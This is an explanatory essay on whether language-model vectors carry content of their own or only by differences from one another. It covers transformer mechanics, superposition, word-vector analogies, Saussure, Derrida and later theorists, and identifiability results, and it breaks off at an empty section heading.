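# Whether representations in language models have content of their own or are defined only by differences

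## How a language model represents words and concepts as vectors

A language model is a neural network, a large system of simple arithmetic units, trained to predict the next piece of a text. The network represents words and concepts as vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers, often several thousand numbers long. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what makes such a list represent one thing rather than another. One tradition, going back to the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, holds that signs have meaning only through their differences from other signs, and some recent writers have extended this idea to language models. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of trained networks, describe features that they can detect, name and switch on one at a time, which look more like representations with content of their own. Judging between the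 two views requires knowing how the vectors arise and what the network does with them.

### From a prompt to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) traced how GPT-2 Medium, an early and fairly small transformer from OpenAI, processed a short prompt. The prompt contained one solved example, that the capital of France is Paris, followed by a question about the capital of Poland.

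A tokeniser first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The network then looks up each token's vector, called its embedding, whose numbers were learned in training. *VASAE* (2026), a study of features in two open models, lists typical sizes. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, embeddings of 768 numbers and 12 layers, while Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, embeddings of 4,096 numbers and 32 layers. Before the layers process it, the vector for "Poland" is the same in every text, apart from some added information about its position.

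Each layer then computes an update and adds it to the vector it received, so the vector at any depth is the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The list of numbers at one layer for one position in the text is called an activation vector. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part compares the current vector with those at earlier positions and adds a mixture of the information they carry, weighted by how well each one matches. The feed-forward part processes each position separately.

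The model predicts the next token from the final activation vector at the last position. A second table holds an unembedding vector for every token in the vocabulary. The model scores each token by taking the dot product of its unembedding vector and the final activation vector, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. In a two-dimensional example with invented numbers, the final activation vector is (2, 1), and the unembedding vectors are (3, 1) for "Warsaw", (1, 2) for "Paris" and (−1, 0) for "banana". The score for "Warsaw" is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7, while "Paris" gets 4 and "banana" gets −2. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, here about 95% for "Warsaw", 5% for "Paris" and almost zero for "banana".

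Merullo and his co-authors applied this last step after every layer to see which token each intermediate vector would have produced. Neither "Poland" nor "Warsaw" stood out in the first several layers. By layer 18 the top token was "Poland", and after layer 19 it was "Warsaw". The feed-forward part of layer 19 caused this change by adding a single vector.

### Patterns over many units

Each position in an activation vector corresponds to one unit of the network. The simplest way to represent concepts would be to give each concept its own unit, which *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls a local representation. The paper contrasts this with a distributed representation, in which a pattern of activity over many units represents each concept and each unit helps represent many concepts. The table shows both schemes for four concepts, again with invented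 values.

| Concept | One unit per concept (four units) | Distributed (three units) |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.2, 0.7 |
| dog | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.3, 0.9 |
| car | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.6 |
| bus | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 |

With one unit per concept, all concepts are the same distance apart, about 1.41, so cat is no closer to dog than to bus. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives this as a standard reason for abandoning such vectors, along with their need for as many dimensions as there are words. In the distributed scheme, cat is about 0.24 from dog and 1.07 from car, and no single unit represents cat. The third unit is active for all four concepts, so knowing only that it is active isn't enough to tell which one is present.

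When concepts share units, learning about one also affects the others. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by changing the connections that lead out of the active units. The pattern for gorillas uses many of the same units, so its effects change too. A local scheme needs some extra mechanism to generalise in this way. The overlap causes harmful interference when the facts are unrelated. A designer could prevent this by placing all the patterns at right angles to one another, but Hinton and colleagues point out that this would also remove the automatic generalisation.

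The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* says that in a local scheme, the link between a unit and its concept is conventional, and nothing about the unit's firing relates it to other concepts. It argues that in a distributed scheme, the similarities and differences between patterns represent how concepts are related. This is an early reason to think that differences are an important part of what gives representations in neural networks their content, although it leaves open whether they are all of it.

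### Directions, features and superposition

A vector of 4,096 numbers specifies a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction is a way of moving through that space. In the table, lowering the first number and raising the second leads from the animals to the vehicles, so the direction (−1, 1, 0), which combines two units, roughly separates the two groups. Single units in the residual stream have no special status, because the model would behave exactly as before if one rotated the whole space together with the weights that act on it.

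Researchers therefore look for features, the properties they take a model to represent, and usually identify each feature with a direction. If several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. For example, the vector for a text about the Matterhorn's tall, symmetric, pyramidal peak could extend far along the directions for tallness, symmetry and pyramids at once (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*). The term "feature" is widely used, but its definition is not fully settled. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three working definitions and were not confident enough in any of them to insist on it.

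A language model has more features to represent than its vectors have dimensions. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b uses vectors of 2,880 numbers, according to *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), and has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, according to *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026). The tokens alone outnumber the dimensions by about seventy to one, and there are also concepts that take several words to express. A space of 2,880 dimensions has room for at most 2,880 directions at right angles to one another. The network fits in more features than that by storing them along directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

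Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in very small networks. One network had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was usually absent, the network stored more of them, with some interference between them.

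A model can reliably represent five features in two dimensions only if those features rarely occur together. Suppose the features A, B, C, D and E have directions spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. If only A is present, at strength 1, the reading along A is 1, the readings along its two neighbours are 0.31, and the other two are −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from each reading and setting negative results to zero leaves only A. If A and C are both present at strength 1, the readings along A and C fall to 0.19, while the reading along B, which lies between them, is 0.62. The same procedure then removes A and C and leaves only B, which is absent.

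The researchers who obtained these results were unsure how far they carry over to full-sized models, and Beckmann and Queloz still describe superposition as a working hypothesis. Superposition would explain why inspecting a language model's units one by one reveals little, since any single unit may contribute to dozens or hundreds of unrelated features. Researchers try to separate the features with tools such as sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rebuild each activation vector from a few active features.

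### The arithmetic of word vectors

The idea that a direction can encode a concept predates the transformer. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) trace it to a 1973 proposal by the psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson, who treated concepts as points in a space and the relation between two concepts as the difference between their points. Solving an analogy then means finding the fourth corner of a parallelogram.

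Forty years later, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, found the same structure in vectors that a network had learned only by predicting words in news text. For example, suppose each word's vector has two numbers, with man at (1, 1), woman at (1, 3), king at (5, 2) and queen at (5.1, 3.8). King minus man plus woman gives (5, 4), and the nearest word is queen. The real vectors had between 80 and 1,600 numbers. On a test of 8,000 grammatical analogies, such as "see" is to "saw" as "return" is to "returned", the best set of vectors gave the right answer almost 40% of the time. Guessing would be right a small fraction of 1% of the time.

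This famous example is somewhat weaker than its fame suggests. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, examined the usual practice of excluding the three input words from the possible answers. Without that exclusion, the nearest word to the result was the starting word ("king", in this case) 93% of the time. For plurals, picking the nearest neighbour of the starting word, without any subtraction, gave the right answer in 70% of cases. Part of the success therefore comes from related words lying close together, whatever the direction between them. The parallelogram still has some support. When Liu and colleagues asked people to rate completed analogies, those that fitted the parallelogram more closely in a set of word vectors tended to get better ratings.

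Vector arithmetic offers some support to both sides of the dispute about differences. Researchers find the gender direction by subtracting one word's vector from another's, which fits the view that contrast is fundamental. But the direction also applies to words that weren't used to compute it, as if it had a meaning of its own.

Unlike these older word vectors, a transformer's vector for a word varies with the layer and the context. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, explains that the older models assign one fixed vector to each word, so "bank" has the same vector in a sentence about loans as in a sentence about rivers. A transformer also starts from a fixed embedding, but attention then adds information from the surrounding text. With "water", "mud" and "fish" nearby, the activation vector for "bank" moves towards the riverside sense.

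These vectors also encode much more than meaning, including spelling and grammatical form. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested the older word-vector arithmetic on activation vectors from Llama-2-7b, with problems such as Athens minus Greece plus China. The nearest word was correct 47% of the time with the raw vectors, and 80% of the time when they first transformed the vectors with weights from attention heads (components of the attention part) that copy word meanings. Their explanation is that the analogy holds within a part of the space devoted to meaning, and that other information obscures it elsewhere.

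Merullo and colleagues used vector addition to change the output of GPT-2 Medium. They added the update that had turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" while the model was processing nonsense text in which "China" kept recurring. "Beijing" became the model's top prediction, although nothing in the text concerned capitals. The effect varied across the whole set of countries, but on average the correct capital rose from about tenth place to third, and it came first in 21.3% of cases.

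### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the physical or numerical pattern that represents something, from its content, which is what the pattern represents. In a car's fuel gauge, the angle of the needle is the vehicle and the amount of fuel in the tank is the content. Someone can measure the angle exactly without learning anything about fuel, and another car may show the same content with a row of lights. In a language model, the numbers in an activation vector are the vehicle, and what they represent, such as Poland or being a capital city, is the content. Someone who had a complete list of the numbers could not tell from the list alone what they represent.

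It is not obvious which pattern should count as the vehicle of content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Nicholas Shea has proposed that content attaches to the relationships between clusters of activation patterns, not to any individual activation. If so, studying one vector in isolation would miss the content.

Most of the evidence about what the vectors represent comes from three methods. In probing, researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a property from activation vectors, such as whether a noun is plural. In feature analysis, they break each activation vector down into a few features from a large learned set and examine which texts activate each feature. In intervention, they change an activation while the model is running and observe the effect, as in the experiment with China and Beijing.

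The results of these methods support different answers to whether a vector stands for something by itself or only by its place among other vectors. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) defends the view that a word's meaning in such a model lies in its nearness to other words, but takes seriously the rival possibility that "king" is a combination of features such as masculine, royal and leader.

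## The claim that there are only differences

The view that a word's meaning lies in its place among other words is much older than language models. Its classic statement is Saussure's *Course in General Linguistics* (1916), which his students and colleagues compiled from lecture notes and published three years after his death.

### Saussure on value

In Saussure's account, a sign joins two mental items: a concept, which he called the signified, and a sound-image, the mind's impression of a sound, which he called the signifier. The link between them is arbitrary, since nothing about an ox makes the French *boeuf* a better name for it than the German *Ochs*. He also held that without language, thought is a shapeless mass in which no idea is distinct from any other. He therefore rejected the idea that a language is a list of names for things people could already tell apart.

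He called what a sign is worth within a language its value, and he explained it with money. To know what a five-franc coin is worth, one has to know that it buys a certain amount of something unlike itself, such as bread, and how it compares with other money, such as a one-franc coin or a dollar. In the same way, a speaker can exchange a word for an idea and compare it with other words. French *mouton* and English *sheep* can have the same signification, because both can stand for the same animal. They differ in value, because English has a second word, *mutton*, for the meat, while French uses *mouton* for both.

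Saussure thought that related words limit one another throughout a language. French has *redouter*, *craindre* and *avoir peur* for dreading, fearing and being afraid, and if *redouter* did not exist, its content would go to the other two. Similarly, in grammar, the Sanskrit plural has a different value from the French one because Sanskrit has a separate form for two of a thing, such as eyes or arms. He concluded that concepts have no positive content and are most precisely characterised as what the others are not.

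He made the same claim about sounds, where his evidence is stronger. A French speaker can pronounce *r* at the back of the mouth, with a trill of the tongue tip, or even like the *ch* in German *Bach*, without causing confusion. A German speaker can't replace *r* with *ch*, because German distinguishes the two. A sound only has to stay distinct from the other sounds in its language. One side of a contrast can even be empty. The Czech word *žena* (woman) has the genitive plural *žen*, with no ending, and the bare form marks the genitive plural only because it differs from *žena*.

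The examples about concepts establish less. They show that a word's range depends on which other words the language has, but not that it depends only on them. The comparison of *sheep* with *mouton* even seems to require something besides other words, since it relies on the difference between a live animal and a piece of meat, which French speakers can surely tell apart. A defender of Saussure could reply that they do so with other French words, such as *viande* (meat), so the distinction still depends on contrasts within the language. The example doesn't settle which view is right.

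### The qualification in the *Course*

Saussure summed up his account of language by saying that it contains "only differences without positive terms". Normally a difference depends on the things that differ. Two people differ in height, for example, because each of them has a height. Saussure thought that language has no items that exist independently of their differences.

In the next paragraph, Saussure restricted the claim to concepts and sounds considered separately from each other. A whole sign, which pairs a concept with a sound, is something positive, and he called such pairings the only kind of fact that a language has. Strictly speaking, he therefore called two whole signs distinct rather than different, and the relation between them opposition.

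The restriction helps opponents of the differential claim less than it seems to. The pairing of a certain sound with a certain concept is a positive fact, but the concept still has no content apart from its contrasts with other concepts. Gasparov (2017), in *Lost and not found*, describes the same dependence from another side: neither the form nor the meaning of a sign exists outside their relation to each other. In a language model, the pairing of each token with its embedding is likewise a positive fact, however the embedding gets its content.

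A further remark in the *Course* makes it harder to tell what the theory covers. Saussure said that a word's value can change while its meaning and sound stay the same, because a neighbouring word has changed. That would make value only a part of meaning, or something separate from it. But a few pages earlier he had said that there would be no signification without value. He admitted that the distinction was subtle, and the text may be less clear because he did not write the book himself.

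### Derrida's extension

Derrida (1982) took the idea further in *Différance*, an essay that began as a lecture in 1968. He quoted Saussure's passage on differences at length, but the quotation ends one sentence before Saussure's qualification. He also wrote that the principle of difference affects the totality of the sign, whereas Saussure had said that the negative description does not apply to the sign as a whole. The two agree about concepts taken alone. Derrida first concludes that no concept is ever present in itself, referring only to itself, because every concept belongs to a chain in which it refers to others.

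Derrida then added time to his account of difference. The French verb *différer* means both to differ and to defer, and he deliberately misspelled the noun *différence* as *différance* to cover both senses. He argued that each element of a text keeps a mark of the elements before it, which he called a trace, and is already affected by its relation to those still to come. He rejected the traditional view that a sign stands in for a temporarily absent thing or meaning that a reader could in principle get back to. In his view, there is no such endpoint outside the movement from sign to sign. He argued that something must have produced the differences themselves, but he refused to attribute them to a mind or a thing outside them.

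Derrida's premise implies that no concept has its content alone, but not that concepts have no settled content, since things that depend on one another can still have definite values. In the equations x + y = 10 and x − y = 2, the value of each unknown depends on the other, yet x is 6 and y is 4. Mutual dependence alone doesn't determine whether a language is like a pair of equations with one solution or like a system whose values never settle.

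### Cilliers and neural networks

The South African philosopher Paul Cilliers applied these ideas to neural networks in his book *Complexity and Postmodernism* (1998). His examples were much smaller than today's models. One, built by Rumelhart and McClelland, learned to produce the past tense of English verbs from the present tense. In Cilliers's account of such cases, as Spurrett (1999) explains in *A Review Article*, researchers who analysed the weights of a trained network (the numbers that set the strength of its connections) found nothing that counted as a representation of the kind of thing the network processed. Nor could they rigorously describe its processing as following rules.

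Cilliers equated the weights with Derrida's traces. In passages that Van Der Merwe (2021) quotes in *On Paul Cilliers' Approach to Complexity*, Cilliers says that a single weight has no content and becomes significant only in large patterns of interaction. A node, his term for a unit, gets its significance from its weighted connections to other nodes, not from any characteristic of its own. He was attacking the traditional assumption that a meaningful sign is a token with positive content. Spurrett notes that Cilliers wanted to challenge the traditional status of representation but did not reject representation altogether.

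Much of this agrees with what Hinton and colleagues wrote about distributed representation in 1986. But a distributed representation can still have content of its own. That no single unit stands for cats is a fact about the vehicle, meaning whatever carries the content. No single letter of the word "cat" stands for cats either, but that alone doesn't show that the word gets its meaning from its contrast with "dog". Likewise, a pattern such as (0.9, 0.2, 0.7) might represent cats by itself, although none of its three numbers does. The weights Cilliers described relate parts of the vehicle to each other, and he needed a further argument to get from these to relations between contents, such as the contrast between cats and dogs.

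He also thought that there was no abstract procedure for describing how a trained network solves its problem, only complex patterns of relationships. That turned out to be too pessimistic. Merullo and colleagues, for example, found the single update in GPT-2 Medium that changes "Poland" into "Warsaw".

Neither of these two critics disputed what Cilliers said about meaning. Spurrett thought the book was good but objected to its neglect of chaos theory, its treatment of earlier philosophers and its remarks on ethics. He also questioned Cilliers's distinction between complex systems, whose many parts interact richly and feed back on one another, and merely complicated ones such as a jumbo jet. Spurrett pointed out that his old laptop was merely complicated by this standard, yet it could run a simulated neural network, which was complex. Whether a system is complex therefore seems to depend on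 the level of description. Whether it has content might too, in which case a network could have none at the level of single weights and a good deal at the level of directions.

Cilliers believed that every model of a complex system is provisional and tied to a context. He also believed that neural networks model such systems better than sets of rules do. Van Der Merwe argues that the first belief undermines the second. One could reply that networks are merely the best models by present standards, but Van Der Merwe answers that quantum theory would then be no better in the end than astrology. This does not seem to follow, because a standard can be open to revision and still be better than its rivals. The objection also concerns only the use of neural networks to model something else, such as a brain or a language. When the network itself is under study, the objection does not affect the claim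 that its meanings lie in relations.

### Weatherby, Wolfendale and Gunkel on language models

Leif Weatherby, a professor of German at New York University, argues in *Language Machines* (2025) that language models match the theory of language that Saussure and his European successors developed. In an interview with Robin Manley, he said that a word's value comes from its position in the matrix of all words and has no positive content. He compared this to Marx's treatment of value and price. On his account, the system of signs comes first, and the ability to refer to a rock or to one's mother arises from it.

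Weatherby bases this partly on how developers make the models. Training compresses an enormous amount of text into one system, and users then draw on that whole. He also argues that the models have captured language along its most essential axis, because nobody can reliably tell their output from human writing. Their fluency shows that they have captured a great deal, but it is weak evidence of how they did so, because a system built from features with their own contents might write just as well.

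The philosopher Peter Wolfendale states the technical version of the claim most plainly in *Computation and its Connotations*, his review of Weatherby's book. He writes that in Word2Vec, an early method for learning word vectors, the absolute value of a word's vector is irrelevant and only its value relative to other word vectors matters. Two networks that start from different random weights and train on the same texts tend to arrive at the same relative values. Wolfendale thinks this vindicates what Weatherby calls the differential hypothesis, that relations of difference in a system of arbitrary signs principally determine linguistic meaning. The word "principally" allows for other influences on meaning, and Wolfendale, who explains meaning through inference, thinks Weatherby neglects the part words play in reasoning.

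The agreement between separately trained networks suggests that the particular numbers are arbitrary, much as the pronunciation of the French *r* is, but it doesn't explain why the relations agree. Both networks were trained on the same texts, which were mostly written about one shared world. Someone who thinks representations have content of their own could therefore cite the same result.

In *The Differance Engine*, Gunkel (2026) makes the broader claim that language models put Derrida's idea into practice. He sees differing in the embeddings, where the significance of "dog" depends on how its vector relates to those of "puppy", "pet" and "cat", not on any intrinsic property of the token. He sees deferring in the way a model writes one token at a time, so that the significance of each token is not settled until later ones follow. He also argues that because the model works only with tokens,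 nothing beyond the relations between them could anchor their meaning.

Gunkel quotes Weatherby's view that an analysis of computational language can proceed without Derrida's revision of Saussure, and defends the opposite. On deferral, the way a transformer works favors Weatherby's view. In a GPT-type model, attention reaches only backwards, so later tokens don't change the activation vectors at earlier positions. A later word can change how a reader should understand an earlier one, but only the vectors at later positions can reflect this. The model's weights are also fixed while people use it, so, as Weatherby told Manley, users query a cross-section of language, which is close to what Saussure wanted linguists to study.

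Many current models process images as well as text, so they seem to depend on more than words. Gunkel answers in a footnote that images and other media are also a kind of writing, since they reach the model as digital data. This is a very broad use of "writing", because the pixels in a photograph of a dog depend on the light that came from that dog, while the letters of "dog" don't depend on how dogs look.

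### Three readings of the claim

"Only differences" can mean at least three things in these discussions, and each has its own opposite.

| Reading | Claim | Opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Only the positions of vectors relative to one another matter | The zero point of the space and the length of a vector also matter |
| Identity | Relations among representations fix what each one represents | A representation could have its content even if there were no others |
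| Reference | Content never reaches beyond relations inside the system | Some content is about things in the world |

The position reading is about the vehicle. Adding 10 to the first number in every vector of the earlier table of animals and vehicles changes cat from (0.9, 0.2, 0.7) to (10.9, 0.2, 0.7) and dog from (0.8, 0.3, 0.9) to (10.8, 0.3, 0.9). They are still about 0.24 apart, and all the other distances are unchanged. If only relative positions matter, a model that used these vectors would behave exactly as before, but if the zero point matters, its behaviour could change a great deal, because all four vectors are now much longer and point in nearly the same direction.

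The other two readings are about content. The identity reading is a strong form of holism, the view that what a word or representation means depends on its relations to many or all others. Grindrod's account of word meaning is also holist. The opposite of holism is atomism, the view that a representation could have its meaning even if no other representation had one. The reference reading adds that nothing outside the system contributes to content and that content is not about anything outside the system.

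None of the three claims simply follows from another. Consider a shipping office with a chart that has one dot for each port, entered by a surveyor who visited the ports one by one. The clerks use the chart only to measure distances, so the position claim is true, because sliding the whole pattern of dots across the sheet would not affect their work. But the identity claim is false, because each dot stands for its port as a result of the surveyor's visit, and would do so even if it were the only dot on the chart.

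The identity claim can be true of university grades while the position claim is false. Suppose a B means only that a piece of work was worse than an A and better than a C, so that relations fix what each grade represents. The registrar stores A, B and C as 4, 3 and 2 and multiplies each grade by the credits for the course, so an A in a three-credit course earns 12 points and a C in a five-credit course earns 10. If the registrar adds 10 to every stored grade, the gaps between the grades stay the same, but the A now earns 42 points and the C earns 60, which reverses their ranking.

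Content fixed by relations can still be about the world. For example, a geographer might know that twelve unlabelled dots on a sheet show the twelve largest cities in Spain. The distances between the dots probably fit only one way of matching them to cities, so they determine which dot represents the real city of Seville. The geographer still needs to know from outside the sheet that it is a map of Spain. Conversely, content can be about the system itself without depending on contrasts with other representations. A program might contain a single indicator that switches on when the program's memory is full. The indicator carries information only about the program, yet it would work the same way if the program had no other indicator.

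Wolfendale's remark about Word2Vec is a claim about position, while Saussure's account of concepts is a claim about identity. Saussure largely left reference aside, since his sign joins a concept to a sound-image rather than to a thing. Weatherby also makes the identity claim, but he thinks the system gives rise to reference. Gunkel moves through position, identity and reference, starting from distances between embeddings and concluding that nothing beyond the tokens anchors their meaning. He adds that Derrida never denied that words have referents, but held that people have access to them only through interpretation and that referents too have the structure of a trace.

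### The argument for differences and the argument against

The case for the differential claim can draw on all of these writers and on the methods of interpretability research. Put as premises, it runs:

1. Only the relative positions of vectors affect what a language model does.
2. The relations among representations are enough to identify what each one represents.
3. The tools of interpretability recover only contrasts between representations.
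4. Therefore, no representation in the model has positive content.

The first premise rules out the zero point and a vector's length as sources of content. The second places content in relations instead. The third is a reply to researchers who report finding single features. The gender direction came from a subtraction, and a probe for plural nouns needs examples of both plurals and singulars. If every method works like this, what looks like a single feature may be one side of a contrast.

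Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion could be false. A fingerprint is enough to identify a person, but it doesn't make her who she is, and relations might likewise identify a representation without giving it its content. The third premise may reflect only a limit of the tools. The argument is much stronger if we also assume that content must affect what the model does. Content must then lie in something that has such an effect, and by the first premise only relative positions do. An opponent can still object that an activation vector is related to the inputs that cause it as well as to other vectors, and that its content might come from its relation to those inputs.

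The opposing argument starts from what researchers do with features:

1. Researchers can detect a single feature in an activation vector without comparing it with other features.
2. Changing that feature alone has a stable effect on what the model does.
3. The activity of the feature tracks something in the world.
4. Therefore, the feature has positive content.

A smoke alarm meets all of these conditions. An inspector can check whether it is sounding without looking at any other alarm, the sound reliably sends people out of the building, and the alarm goes off when there is smoke. Its sound would mean the same if it were the only alarm in the world. If features in a language model are like this, the differential claim is false of them.

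Each premise has a weak point. A detector needs a threshold, and setting it requires comparing texts with and without the feature, so the choice of texts may bring in other features. An effect is always a change from what the model would otherwise have done, and it may be less stable than the premise requires. For example, the "Warsaw" update usually failed to move the right capital to first place in other contexts. The premise about the world is weak for a model trained only on text, because such a model has processed the word "smoke" many times but has never had contact with smoke itself.

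The two sides may also have different contrasts in mind. A smoke alarm's signal depends on the difference between smoke and clear air. If that were enough to make its content differential, the claim would be true of every possible signal and would be uninformative about language models. An atomist can accept that a feature has to be present at some times and absent at others, but denies that its content depends on which other representations the system has, in the way that the value of *sheep* depends on *mutton*.

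The two kinds of contrast are easy to confuse. The missing ending of the Czech *žen* has a grammatical meaning only because the language also has *žena*, although it looks like a plain case of absence. To show that a feature for cats is differential in the sense that matters, one would have to show that it would represent something else if the model had different representations of dogs, cars and other alternatives. Showing that the feature is off when no cats are mentioned would not be enough.

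## Whether only relative positions matter inside a model

The argument for the differential claim starts from the premise that only the relative positions of vectors affect what a language model does. This premise holds exactly for the unembedding vectors, which the model uses to score each possible next token, but not for activation vectors in general, because several steps in a transformer depend on where a vector lies relative to zero.

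### Softmax and the unembedding vectors

The true part of the premise follows from softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. For n tokens with scores s₁ to sₙ, the probability of the first token is

p₁ = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)),

where exp(s) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power s. For three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. They add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Adding 5 to every score multiplies all the exponentials by about 148. That factor appears both above and below the line, so it cancels, and the probabilities stay exactly as they were. The size of the gaps between scores does matter, since doubling the scores to 4, 2 and 0 raises the first probability to 0.867.

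A token's score is the dot product of its unembedding vector and the final activation vector. Adding one fixed vector to every unembedding vector therefore adds the same number to every score and leaves the predictions unchanged, as Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) note in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the final activation vector was (2, 1), and the scores were 7 for "Warsaw", 4 for "Paris" and −2 for "banana". Adding (10, −4) to all three unembedding vectors raises each score by 16, to 23, 20 and 14, and "Warsaw" still gets a probability of about 95%.

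Mathematicians remove the arbitrary part by choosing any token as a pivot and subtracting its unembedding vector from every token's vector. With "banana" as the pivot, "Warsaw" becomes (4, 1), "Paris" becomes (2, 2) and "banana" becomes (0, 0). The scores are now 9, 6 and 0, and the gaps between them are unchanged, as they would be with any other pivot. This is very close to Saussure's description of value. A token's unembedding vector does not determine its probability by itself. A model with only one token in its vocabulary would give that token a probability of 1 whatever its vector was.

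Shifting the final activation vector does change the model's predictions. If (−2, 2) is added to it and the original unembedding vectors stay the same, it becomes (0, 3). "Warsaw" then scores 3, "Paris" 6 and "banana" 0, so the model predicts "Paris" with a probability of about 95%. Adding (−2, 2) to the final activation vector of every text would change the predictions even though it would preserve all the distances between those vectors. The zero point of these vectors also matters, because an activation vector of zeros would give every token the same score, and so the same probability, whatever the unembedding vectors were.

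### What equal predictions imply about the vectors

Adding the same vector to every unembedding is one of the changes that preserve a model's predictions. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, worked out all such changes for the last step of a language model. They treat a model as two functions, one that maps each text to its final activation vector and one that maps each token to its unembedding vector. Two models are distribution-equivalent if they assign the same probability to every possible next token after every text. Identifiability results describe how far the vectors of two such models can differ.

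Earlier results, such as one by Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2021), relied on a diversity condition. The final activation vectors must span the whole space, and so must the differences between the unembedding vectors and the pivot. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that GPT-2 easily satisfies this condition because it has many more tokens than dimensions.

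If one model meets the condition and an equivalent model has the same number of dimensions, an invertible linear map turns the final activation vectors of one into those of the other. A linear map can rotate, stretch or skew a space but keeps the zero point in place, and it is invertible if a second map can undo it.

The proof uses simultaneous equations. With "banana" as the pivot, the scores in the example were 9 for "Warsaw" and 6 for "Paris". If the activation vector is (a, b), then 4a + b = 9 and 2a + 2b = 6, and the only solution is (2, 1). An equivalent model must produce the same 9 and 6 from its own unembedding vectors, so its activation vector solves a similar pair of equations. The unembedding vectors don't vary from text to text, so a single linear map connects the two models' activation vectors for all texts.

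For example, a second model could triple the first number of every activation vector and divide the first number of every unembedding vector by three. All its scores would be the same as the first model's. The table shows the effect on invented activation vectors for four texts, about a cat, a dog, a car and a bus.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| dog | (2, 1) | (6, 1) |
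| car | (1, 3) | (3, 3) |
| bus | (2, 3) | (6, 3) |
| Step from cat to dog | (1, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Step from car to bus | (1, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Distance from cat to dog | 1 | 3 |
| Distance from cat to car | 2 | 2 |
| Angle between cat and dog | 18° | 9° |

The two steps are parallel in both models because every linear map keeps parallel lines parallel, but distances and angles can change. In the second model, the nearest neighbour of cat is car, although both models make the same predictions. The distance between cat and dog is also larger than in the first model, but the angle between them is smaller, so the two usual measures of similarity give opposite results.

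This is a problem for Grindrod's view that a word's meaning lies in its nearness to other words, at least if content must affect predictions. Two models that make the same predictions must agree on which directions are parallel, but they can disagree on which words are near each other. This is one reason some researchers have proposed the causal inner product, a special way of measuring angles. A holist could reply that the steps before the last restrict the choice of measure, and in parts of the network they do.

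The claim that only relative positions matter doesn't fully hold either. For the unembedding vectors, the theorem matches only differences from the pivot, which fits the claim. But for the activation vectors, it matches the vectors themselves, and the zero vector of one model corresponds to the zero vector of the other.

### When some dimensions have no effect

Marconato and colleagues' theorem also covers models that fail the diversity condition or have different numbers of dimensions. Their simplest example has three tokens, with unembedding vectors (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). All three have the same first number, so the first number of an activation vector adds the same amount to every score and doesn't affect the predictions. The researchers distorted that number with a wave-shaped function, and the predictions stayed the same although no linear map connected the old vectors to the new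 ones.

Their extended equivalence therefore compares only the parts of the vectors that affect differences between scores. Two models are distribution-equivalent if and only if these effective parts have the same number of dimensions and invertible linear maps connect them. A model with three dimensions can be equivalent to one with two if the third dimension doesn't affect these differences.

Marconato and colleagues use this to derive which linear properties all distribution-equivalent models must share. One such property concerns a text followed by the question "Is the text written in English?". In some models, applying a fixed linear map and a fixed shift to the final activation vector before the question may give the vector after it, in the respects that affect the answer. A simple probe on the earlier vector can then reproduce the probabilities of "yes" and "no". If the property involves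 only the effective parts, it holds either in all distribution-equivalent models or in none.

Parallel differences between unembedding vectors are also shared, but only within the effective part. For example, the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" exactly when, in every text, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of "easy" and "easiest" is a fixed multiple of the same logarithm for "lucky" and "luckiest". Such parallels therefore reflect what a model predicts and not just how it stores words. The researchers point out that four strings of random characters could show the same pattern, so the parallels needn't involve meaning.

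The theorem requires exactly equal probabilities, which separately trained models almost never have. Nielsen and colleagues proved in a 2025 paper that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map brings their vectors close together. In a 2026 paper, they showed that two models do have similar vectors if their scores are close after being centred on zero. How similar separately trained models are in practice has to be measured. The results also cover only the last activation vector before softmax, and most of a transformer's computation happens earlier.

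### Shifting activations inside the network

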